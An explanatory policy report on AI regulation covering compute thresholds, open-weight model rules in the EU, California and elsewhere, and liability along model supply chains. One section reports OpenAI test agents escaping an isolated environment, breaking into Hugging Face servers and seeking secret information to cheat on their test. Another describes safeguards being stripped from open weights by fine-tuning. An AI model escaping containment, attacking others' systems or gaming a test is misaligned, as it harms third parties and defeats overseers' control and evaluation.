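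Kumar and Manning got the ranges by drawing the uncertain values at random many times. Growth of 4.1 times a year compounds to a factor of about 280 over four years, so a small error in the first step has a large effect by 2028.

The data come from a list of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The list leaves out many smaller models, so the median forecasts are probably somewhat low. The number of regulated models may also differ from the forecast. The EU does not regulate models that developers offer only elsewhere, and it may not treat every image or video generator as general-purpose, but companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

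A more serious problem is that the pattern in step 3 ends in 2023, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models work longer on each answer. If developers use their extra compute for these purposes or for experiments, fewer models will pass 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expect.

In April 2025 the American threshold covered only two models, which could reasonably be called "frontier" models. Even at the low end of the forecast, it would cover 45 and no longer separate the leaders from the rest. The EU's small AI Office might have to supervise more than a hundred models presumed to pose systemic risk.

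Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median count stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a developer could gain or lose duties because of a competitor's training run.

### Better methods and borrowed abilities

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers buy more chips and improve their training methods. Models with unremarkable abilities begin to pass it, and a dangerous model may stay below it because developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute.

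Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, and that in 2026 it takes 10^26 operations. By 2028 it would take 2.5 × 10^25, well below the threshold in California and New York. Until 2030, the EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover a model trained with just enough compute to have the ability. The rate is invented, but any steady improvement would eventually bring the compute needed below a fixed threshold.

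Recent data from OpenAI suggest that improvement can also be sudden. In November 2026 the company published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

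More compute alone probably does not explain the change. Loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. If compute had been growing fourfold each year before February and nothing else changed, it would have had to grow more than 16,000-fold a year afterwards. OpenAI's compute may have grown more slowly than that before February, which would make the required jump smaller. Better algorithms or data may also have contributed, but comparing the two slopes does not show how much each cause contributed. OpenAI measured the models on text from its own codebase, so the drop may partly reflect more training on similar code.

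Developers can also save compute by starting from a model that already exists. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the savings from three ways of doing this:

- Model reuse, including distillation, can cut the compute for a new model by up to about ten times.
- Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, can save 20% to 76%.
- Fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by about 2% once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. Smaller amounts mostly adjust abilities that the model already has, although they can help a lot with a narrow task such as mathematics.

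A developer might need 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model from scratch. If distillation produced a similar model with a tenth of the compute, that model would need 5 × 10^25 operations, which is half the American threshold but five times the EU's. The original RAISE Act had a clause for such cases, but New York removed it in 2026.

The estimates of these savings are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures come from experiments designed for other purposes. The tenfold figure for reuse is also an upper limit, so a legislature that assumed it for every distilled model would often overestimate the developer's savings.

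### Compute used after training

A developer can also devote more compute to inference, the computing done whenever somebody uses the model, without adding to training compute. For example, the software might let the model write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, could sometimes match one trained with 10^26.

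How expensive this is depends on how many questions somebody asks. A model with 49 billion active parameters, such as the preview of Mistral Large 4, uses about 10^11 operations to produce a token, so an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14. An answer that uses a thousand times as much computation takes about 10^17, and a company would have to answer a billion questions this way to use 10^26 operations. That would be a real expense for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the cost of answering a single dangerous question would not stop a person or a small group.

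Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take inference into account when they calculate thresholds, but it's hard to see how they could do this with a single number. A developer knows before release how much compute it used for training, but the amount used for inference depends on the task and can change after release. If the weights are public, the developer may never find out how much inference compute others use. Counting inference would therefore give up two of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which are that the compute is measurable and that developers know the amount in advance.

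### Which operations count?

Two honest developers could report different compute totals for the same model. Biden's executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. SB 53 expressly counts later training, but developers could still disagree about the total because reinforcement learning involves several kinds of computing.

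Here is an invented example of a single model:

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| A second model scoring the attempts | 0.4 × 10^25 |
| Adjusting the weights | 0.5 × 10^25 |

The four rows add up to 1.09 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in California. If the developer counts only pretraining and changes to the weights, the total is 9 × 10^25, and the model is not a frontier model. The developer could argue that the second model was only running, not being trained. A regulator could answer that the scores were part of the training. The statute does not mention scoring models, but its wording favours the regulator.

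Compute thresholds are harder to apply when developers reuse models. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, the large model's training compute contributes to the result. Counting all of that compute would make almost any distilled model a frontier model, including a weak one that runs on a phone, but counting none of it would let the developer build a highly capable model below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that neither the executive order nor the AI Act settles how to treat cases where the original model is below the threshold.

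### Capable models below 10^26

GPT-5 was an early sign that newer and better models would not always use more training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months before GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish its totals, so this is an outside estimate. If the estimate is right, ranking the two models by training compute would put the older and generally weaker one first.

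Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese financial news wire. This is stronger evidence than an outside estimate because Anthropic has the logs, but nobody outside the company has checked it, and the statement does not give totals for individual models.

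It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted operations the way SB 53 does. If its figures cover only pretraining, some of these models could pass 10^26 once reinforcement learning is included. If the figures cover everything SB 53 counts, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

Those laws might still cover Anthropic. "Most" implies that at least one model exceeded the threshold, and a single frontier model makes its developer a frontier developer. But California requires transparency reports only for frontier models, and its incident reports also concern frontier models, so both would be voluntary for a Claude model below the threshold.

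Anthropic was not short of computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis by Josh You for Epoch AI, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A training run costing a few hundred million dollars would be a small part of that quarter's spending. Anthropic evidently used most of its compute for other things, such as serving customers, running experiments or training several smaller models.

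Brookings notes a common worry that companies will keep their training runs just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 to avoid regulation. Anthropic's statement isn't good evidence of this, because a company that already has one model above the threshold gains little by keeping another below it, and training efficiently saves money whatever the law requires. The effect on the law's coverage is the same whether a company stays below the threshold to avoid regulation or to save money.

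Replacing compute with another single measure would not necessarily help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in the same article, supports shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that developers would have to address by other means.

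### Lowering or supplementing the filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence and still argue that a threshold is useful. It misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless ones, but it is inexpensive to apply, and people can check why a model was covered. If too many capable models fall below the 10^26 threshold, a legislature can lower it.

Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest how much lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add to a regulator's caseload. In April 2025, it would have raised the number of covered models from 2 to about 30. At the end of 2028, by the median forecasts, it would raise the number from 81 to 165. That would add more models than in 2025, but it would only about double the caseload, rather than multiply it by about 15.

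A lower threshold would cover many distilled models and probably quite a few of Anthropic's. It would do much less about models that use more compute at inference, which can reduce the training compute they need by a factor of a hundred or more. It would also miss specialised biology models, which would need a separate threshold like the one in Biden's executive order.

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the threshold but change how compute is counted. They recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, and adjusting for the compute saved by reusing or expanding an older model. This would close some gaps, and the fine-tuning rule is easy to apply. The adjustment for reuse is harder because someone has to estimate how much the developer gained from the older model, and it may be simpler to test the new one.

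The smoke alarm comparison also assumes that somebody checks after the alarm goes off. In the EU, the Commission can check, because exceeding 10^25 operations creates only a presumption, so compute is a first filter there. The three American states have no such second step, so officials cannot exempt a harmless model above 10^26 operations or bring in a dangerous one below it. Heim and Koessler's argument for an initial filter therefore gives the American laws only limited support.

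### Why the Hugging Face attack was probably not reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI had instructed the models to hack as part of the test, but not to leave the environment or attack another company, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

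OpenAI said the models had reduced safeguards because the environment was supposed to be isolated. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the company said the models had gone to "extreme lengths" for the narrow goal of finding secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

SB 53 sets two conditions for an incident report. The incident has to involve a frontier model, which depends on compute, and it has to be a "critical safety incident", which depends on what happened. The second condition is the main obstacle to requiring a report of this attack, so the attack is a poor example of a compute threshold failing.

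According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the incidents SB 53 covers are limited to deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". There are no reports of anyone being hurt in the Hugging Face attack. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is a kind of conduct that can count towards a catastrophic risk under the law, but this one did far too little damage to qualify.

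The act also includes a criterion that the summary leaves out. An incident is critical if a frontier model uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. A regulator could argue that OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking and not an escape. But the regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and leaving a badly sealed environment is not necessarily deception. The attack probably did not have to be reported.

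That would be true if OpenAI had trained the models with 10^27 operations or if the threshold were 10^25. But the compute condition could matter if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped and somebody died. The incident would be serious enough for SB 53, but the model would not be a frontier model. Anthropic's statement makes that case less far-fetched than it might have seemed when the legislature passed the act.

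### California's proposed changes

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. His requests included ways to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", Jefferson Public Radio reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, also concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

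The agencies' answer was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the California Government Operations Agency completed with advice from four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, gives the publication date as 16 November. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature turns them into law. Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

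The proposals would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. For an attack like the one on Hugging Face, widening the definition would matter more than shortening the deadline. A developer cannot report an incident before it knows that its own model was responsible, and OpenAI learned this days after Hugging Face noticed the attack.

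The panel would also require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state would then know something about what a company is doing with its models, including those it never releases. Unlike a compute threshold, this requirement would not use compute to decide which models are dangerous.

Accounts of the report differ on who would have to follow the new baseline standards. The governor's press release refers to "all AI developers", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If the legislature covers all developers, a small company with an ordinary chatbot could have to pay for independent testing. Covering only major developers would mean defining an advanced model again, and if Anthropic's figures are right, the 10^26 threshold already excludes some of the models that prompted the debate.

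## What do the rules say once model weights are public?

Most AI laws do not distinguish between a model that stays on its developer's servers and one that anybody can download. Publishing the weights, however, ends most of the developer's control over the model, and neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 can undo copying that has already happened. The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements, unless their model has systemic risk. SB 53 applies the same rules to open and closed frontier models.

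### What publication changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this rollback with the case of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

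Publishing the weights also lets users remove a model's safeguards. Some of a chatbot's protections are separate programs that check requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Developers build others into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, but users can undo that training with fine-tuning. "Unlearning" techniques try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), researchers have broken the best of these techniques by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

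Once one person has disabled an open-weight model's safeguards, others can download the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The developer also can't see how people use downloaded copies of the model. Mistral can still monitor requests that reach Large 4 through its own API and block malicious ones, but it receives nothing from people who run the model themselves.

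Developers build in the most durable protections before the weights exist, chiefly by removing hazardous material from the training data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that this filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But the evidence is mixed. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for tendencies such as toxicity, and Casper and colleagues note that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. A user can also give the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a collection of scientific papers.

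### Which duties still work?

Laws and voluntary codes commonly ask developers to test a model, watch how people use it, report serious incidents, correct faults and, if necessary, withdraw the model or shut it down.

| Duty | Model behind the developer's API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Works | Works, if testers also try the model without its safeguards |
| Monitoring | Developer can review requests | Only the person running a copy can monitor it |
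| Incident reporting | Developer can detect many incidents itself | Developer depends on users, victims or researchers to tell it |
| Correction | One update reaches every user | Developer can publish a better version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | Developer ends access | Developer and hosting sites can delete their copies, but others remain |
| Shutdown | Developer turns off the service | Each operator can turn off its own copy; nobody can turn off all of them |

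General rules that never mention weights rely on the assumption that an operator can log what a system does, fix it and switch it off. The OECD's AI principles, for example, call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The assumption is reasonable for a hiring tool that runs on a downloaded copy of Large 4, because the software firm can do all three. It is wrong for the model as a whole, because no one operates every copy, and it is of little use against someone who downloaded the weights to commit a crime.

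The EU's enforcement powers have the same limit. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Mistral could respond by closing its API and deleting Large 4 from its Hugging Face page. Bengio and colleagues think removal from hosting sites puts off many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. California's proposed power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency would be limited in the same way.

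Duties to secure the weights also lose most of their purpose. The EU's AI Office counts the theft of a systemic-risk model's weights as a serious incident that the provider must report, but anyone can get public weights without stealing them.

Developers must therefore rely mostly on testing before release. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice takes account of how hard it is to monitor open models, and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Testing only the version that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what a skilled user could get from the weights, so Tse and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune their own model for harmful purposes before they publish it, and judge it by the result.

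### Open weights and open source

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI that requires much more than downloadable weights. The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models requires more than the weights but less than the Initiative's definition.

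| | Open-weight model | EU exemption | Open Source Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Public |
| Training code | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Training data | Nothing required | Public summary, as for other models | Enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Licence | Any | Free access, use, modification and distribution | Free use, study, modification and sharing, for any purpose |

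Even the Open Source Initiative does not require developers to publish all their training data, and some could not legally do so. The consultancy inno3's *Open source and AI* criticises the EU's version of open source as minimal, because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. It also warns of "open washing", where a company advertises a model as open but restricts its use in the licence.

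These distinctions hardly matter for security. A licence that forbids making weapons does not stop someone already willing to break the law, and the weights work the same under any licence. The distinctions do affect how much outsiders can learn about a model, and in the EU they determine which duties its provider has.

### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

The Act has one open-source rule for systems and another for models. Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the banned practices in Article 5 or have transparency duties under Article 50.

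Those exceptions cover nearly every situation in which the Act gives a system's provider duties. An open-source hiring tool is still high-risk, and an open-source chatbot still has to tell people they are talking to a machine. An open-source program that sorts holiday photographs is excluded, but its provider would have had almost no duties anyway. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the open-source exception "surprisingly limited".

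Article 53(2), the rule for models, has more effect. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of qualifying open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative inside it. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train them.

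To qualify, the provider must make public the weights, information about the architecture and information about how to use the model. The licence must also be free and open-source, which the Commission explained in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A licence fails if it:

- allows only research or non-commercial use
- forbids users to pass the model on
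- requires extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A provider may still require credit, verify users' identities for security reasons, or forbid uses that would seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate and must not single out particular groups.

The provider also can't charge for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A provider is charging if it makes the model free for academics but not for businesses, sells support that the model needs to work, or offers the model only on a website that carries advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless it is strictly for security. The provider may sell optional services, including a premium version with more features.

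Mistral Large 4 probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption. Mistral requires a separate licence from anyone who offers the model as a service to others, which appears to match the last item on the Commission's list of disqualifying restrictions. If so, Mistral has all four duties under Article 53 even though anyone can download the weights. Mistral could still ask a court to read the exemption more broadly.

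### Losing the exemption

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption no matter how open it is. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model's provider from the rules. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

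The exemption also removes some of the evidence that would show when a model no longer qualifies for it. Other providers must keep technical documentation that includes the amount of compute used for training, but a provider that believes its open-source model is below 10^25 FLOP does not. It must still notify the Commission if the model passes the threshold, and the Commission can ask for information, but officials first need a reason to ask. If the provider is outside Europe, officials may also have no representative to write to.

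### How close are open models to the frontier?

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, based on an Epoch AI index that combines scores from 39 benchmarks. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months. Both estimates rest on data from 2025 or earlier, and the gap in one field, such as hacking, can be smaller or larger than the average over many tests.

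For a regulator, the gap is roughly the time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open one. During that time, developers of closed models can monitor how people use the ability, and others can prepare for it, such as by fixing software the models can attack. Nine months would be enough to fix many programs but probably not to pass a law.

Training compute gives a different picture. The figures below are estimates from the formula C = 6 × N × D:

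- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.
- DeepSeek's V4-Pro used at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Mistral Large 4 would reach 10^25 FLOP after 32 to 34 trillion tokens, but Mistral's announcement did not say how many it used.

Llama 3.1 405B is therefore above the EU's threshold, and the other two may be. For V4-Pro, the result could depend on what DeepSeek counts. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used for all training that adds to a model's abilities and for generating private training data. An estimate 7% higher would put V4-Pro past the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so two estimates made in good faith for this model could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

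Distillation makes it easier for an open model to stay below the threshold, because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model.

On these figures, all three models used well under 10^26 operations, and even Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that amount. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore probably cover few of the leading open-weight models, regardless of how those laws treat openness.

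### The United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Department of Commerce to study powerful models with "widely available" weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks and benefits, decide in advance what would be a reason for concern, and keep the ability to act.

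The NTIA was cautious both about restricting public weights and about leaving them unrestricted, but its approach depended on the government continuing to monitor them. Six months after the report, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it. The report never created duties for developers, and it is now useful mainly as a record of the argument.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no exemption for open-source models and no extra duties for them. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must therefore publish its transparency report no later than the weights, just as it would have to publish the report by the time it offered the model through an API.

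After release, parts of the law have little left to apply to. Large developers have to describe how they secure only "unreleased" weights, which is sensible. But the definition of a critical safety incident also shrinks for an open model:

- Unauthorised access to the weights, or unauthorised changes to them, can count if somebody is hurt. If the licence lets everyone download and alter the model, most access and changes are authorised.
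- Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count. The developer has no controls over a copy on someone else's computer.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk still counts, and so does a loss of control that injures or kills someone.

SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. The developer of a closed model may find the evidence in its own logs, but the developer of an open one may learn of an attack from the news and take much longer to establish that the attacker used its model. The law partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents directly to the state. The transparency report must also give people a way to contact the developer.

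### The November 2026 framework

*Beyond the Binary* points out that the industry has no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, proposed one in November 2026. Their framework is voluntary and applies only to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to risk, so it excludes most open models.

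Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider how people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once somebody removes its safeguards, and how well society could cope with the harm. Because a developer can't control an open model after release, they argue that it should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

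- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if people alter the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as giving access to vetted researchers first or offering an API while evaluation continues.
- Red: the developer suspends or postpones the release.

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If the evaluations had gone badly, Z.AI could still have kept the weights private. Once a model is public, the framework relies mainly on hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, which can check who downloads a model and remove harmful versions. In the EU, however, the AI Act's duties for model providers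 do not fall on these platforms, because the provider is the company that uploads the model, not the site that hosts it.

The framework sets no numerical limits and relies on a developer's "holistic judgment" of its own product, so an outside auditor would have trouble proving that the developer had chosen the wrong zone. Z.AI helped write the rules and supplied the example of good practice, though that does not make the advice wrong.

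The framework also leaves loss of control out of the risks it identifies, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse. There is a plausible reason it might. Bengio and colleagues note that companies building on an open model inherit its flaws, which could include an ability to get around monitoring, and that the developer cannot make them install a corrected version.

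### Should open models have special rules?

The first argument for leaving open models alone is that they have benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let universities, small firms and poorer countries build on one without paying that. People can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, or run it on their own machines so that medical records stay on site. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, which made independent research possible on a model close to the frontier.

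Opponents of special rules also argue that a regulator should look only at "marginal risk", the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Publishing a model that is no better at hacking than ten others would add very little risk. Closed models also have weaknesses, because users trick them into answering forbidden requests and some developers sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to weaken safeguards.

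Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it can fail over a series of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may pass while the total risk grows a great deal. SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It disregards the risk from information only if that information is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing to another model that gives the same advice.

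National rules also have limited reach. Chinese companies now publish many of the leading open models, and a file uploaded in one country is available almost everywhere within minutes. A strict California law might keep a Californian company from publishing its weights and leave users with a foreign model of similar ability. This is a strong objection to a ban by one state or country, but a weaker one to a duty to test, which delays a release without preventing it and can apply to foreign developers who want to do business in that jurisdiction.

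Legislatures may not need a separate law for open models to get the right tests. They could require every frontier developer to test its model in the form people will receive. Developers offering an API would test the model with its filters and monitoring, while those publishing weights would test it after a competent outsider had tried to alter it.

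## Who carries the duties when one company builds on another's model?

General laws put most duties on the companies closest to the final use, while frontier laws put them on the company that trained the original model. A company that alters a model and resells it often has few duties under either kind of law. The EU AI Act covers more of the chain than the American laws do, but a company that fine-tunes a large model will almost never count as the model's provider.

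### Four companies and one hiring tool

In an invented case, a developer in California trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. A second company, the fine-tuner, downloads them, trains the model further on 2 billion tokens of CVs and past hiring decisions, and sells the result to makers of recruitment software. A third company, the toolmaker, builds the altered model into a program that scores and ranks applicants. An employer with offices in Denver and Paris uses the program. All four companies do business in Colorado and the EU.

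The program ranks women below equally qualified men, because the past hiring decisions favoured men.

| Company | What it knows | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training data and test results, but not who downloaded the weights | The next version of the model |
| Fine-tuner | The hiring records it used, but little about the original training data | Its records and the altered weights |
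| Toolmaker | Its instruction to the model, and how the finished program performs in tests | The instruction, the sorting and the choice of model |
| Employer | The job, the applicants and whom it hired | Each decision, and whether to use the program at all |

The employer may notice the pattern first, but it can't tell which company's work caused it. The fine-tuner could remove the cause most easily, by correcting its records and repeating a short training run, but it never sees the rankings. The developer did not cause the fault and does not know the program exists.

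Under the profile by Barrett and colleagues, an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information and capability to act constructively, or has substantially more than others in the chain. Here the fine-tuner would check the hiring records, the toolmaker would test the finished ranking, and the employer would track whom the program rejects. The profile is voluntary. A law can compel all three companies, but only if its definitions include them.

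### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado has passed two laws that could apply to this case, but companies had no duties under either by December 2026. The first, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), is usually called the Colorado AI Act. Its duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. The legislature postponed them to 30 June, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), and then replaced the act before that date.

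Colorado's 2024 act used the OECD's wording for "AI system" and recognised two kinds of company, developers and deployers. The bill as introduced would also have required developers of general-purpose models to explain a model's capabilities, limitations, training process and data to companies that wanted to build it into their own systems. The enacted definitions no longer included general-purpose models.

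Under the enacted version, the toolmaker was clearly a developer and the employer a deployer. The other two companies were harder to classify. A developer was anyone who developed an AI system or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The fine-tuner created that kind of risk, but it changed a model, and the OECD's wording leaves open whether a model alone is a system. The company that built the original model had a better argument for having no duties, because the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, and its model became part of one through other companies' choices.

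The employer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess the software's impact every year. It would have depended on others for much of the information it needed to do this. Developers would have had to provide documentation about training data, limitations and testing, but they could have withheld trade secrets.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The bill's official page, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), records its introduction on 1 May and its final vote on 9 May.

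The new act drops the term "AI system" and regulates "automated decision-making technology". This means technology that processes personal data and computes outputs, such as scores, that people use in decisions about an individual. Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* (2026) notes that this can include software older than today's language models. The act mentions foundation models only in its exemptions for spreadsheets, which do not apply to a spreadsheet that uses such a model. The main duties arise when the technology materially influences a decision about employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services.

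In the hiring case, the four companies have these positions:

- The developer probably has no duties. The act covers the maker of a component only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for such technology. It also exempts a maker whose component ended up there without its "actual knowledge", and a company that publishes weights rarely knows who has used them.
- The fine-tuner is a developer, because it sells a component for scoring applicants and knows what its customers do with it.
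- The toolmaker is a developer too. It must tell the employer what the program is for, what kinds of data trained it ("to the extent known"), what its limitations are, and how to monitor and review its results.
- The employer must tell applicants that it uses the program. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the program's role. If the applicant asks, it must also explain how to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person with authority to overrule the program.

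The fine-tuner's duties have little practical effect. The 2024 act required developers to inform "the deployer or other developer" of a system, while the 2026 act mentions only deployers. The fine-tuner's customer is the toolmaker, which is not a deployer, so the fine-tuner does not clearly have to tell it anything about the hiring records. The toolmaker can then truthfully tell the employer that it doesn't know. The attorney general could argue that the fine-tuner must inform the employer directly, but the two companies may not know of each other.

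The new act also does not require anyone to look for the bias. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessment among the parts the legislature dropped. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, and the new act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable for it.

The legislature also changed the test for a substantial modification. The old test was whether the modification created a new risk of discrimination, and the new test is whether it materially changes the technology's use. If the employer pays a consultant to retrain the program on the employer's own biased records, the program still ranks applicants. The consultant therefore does not become a developer under the clause on modifications, and the toolmaker remains the developer even though the consultant changed the program's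 weights.

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, proposed a compromise for the earlier act. A company that substantially modified a high-risk system would have counted as its developer, but would have been responsible only for the risk it introduced and the information it held. The new act has no such rule, though it would have suited the fine-tuner, which knows a lot about its own records but very little about the original training.

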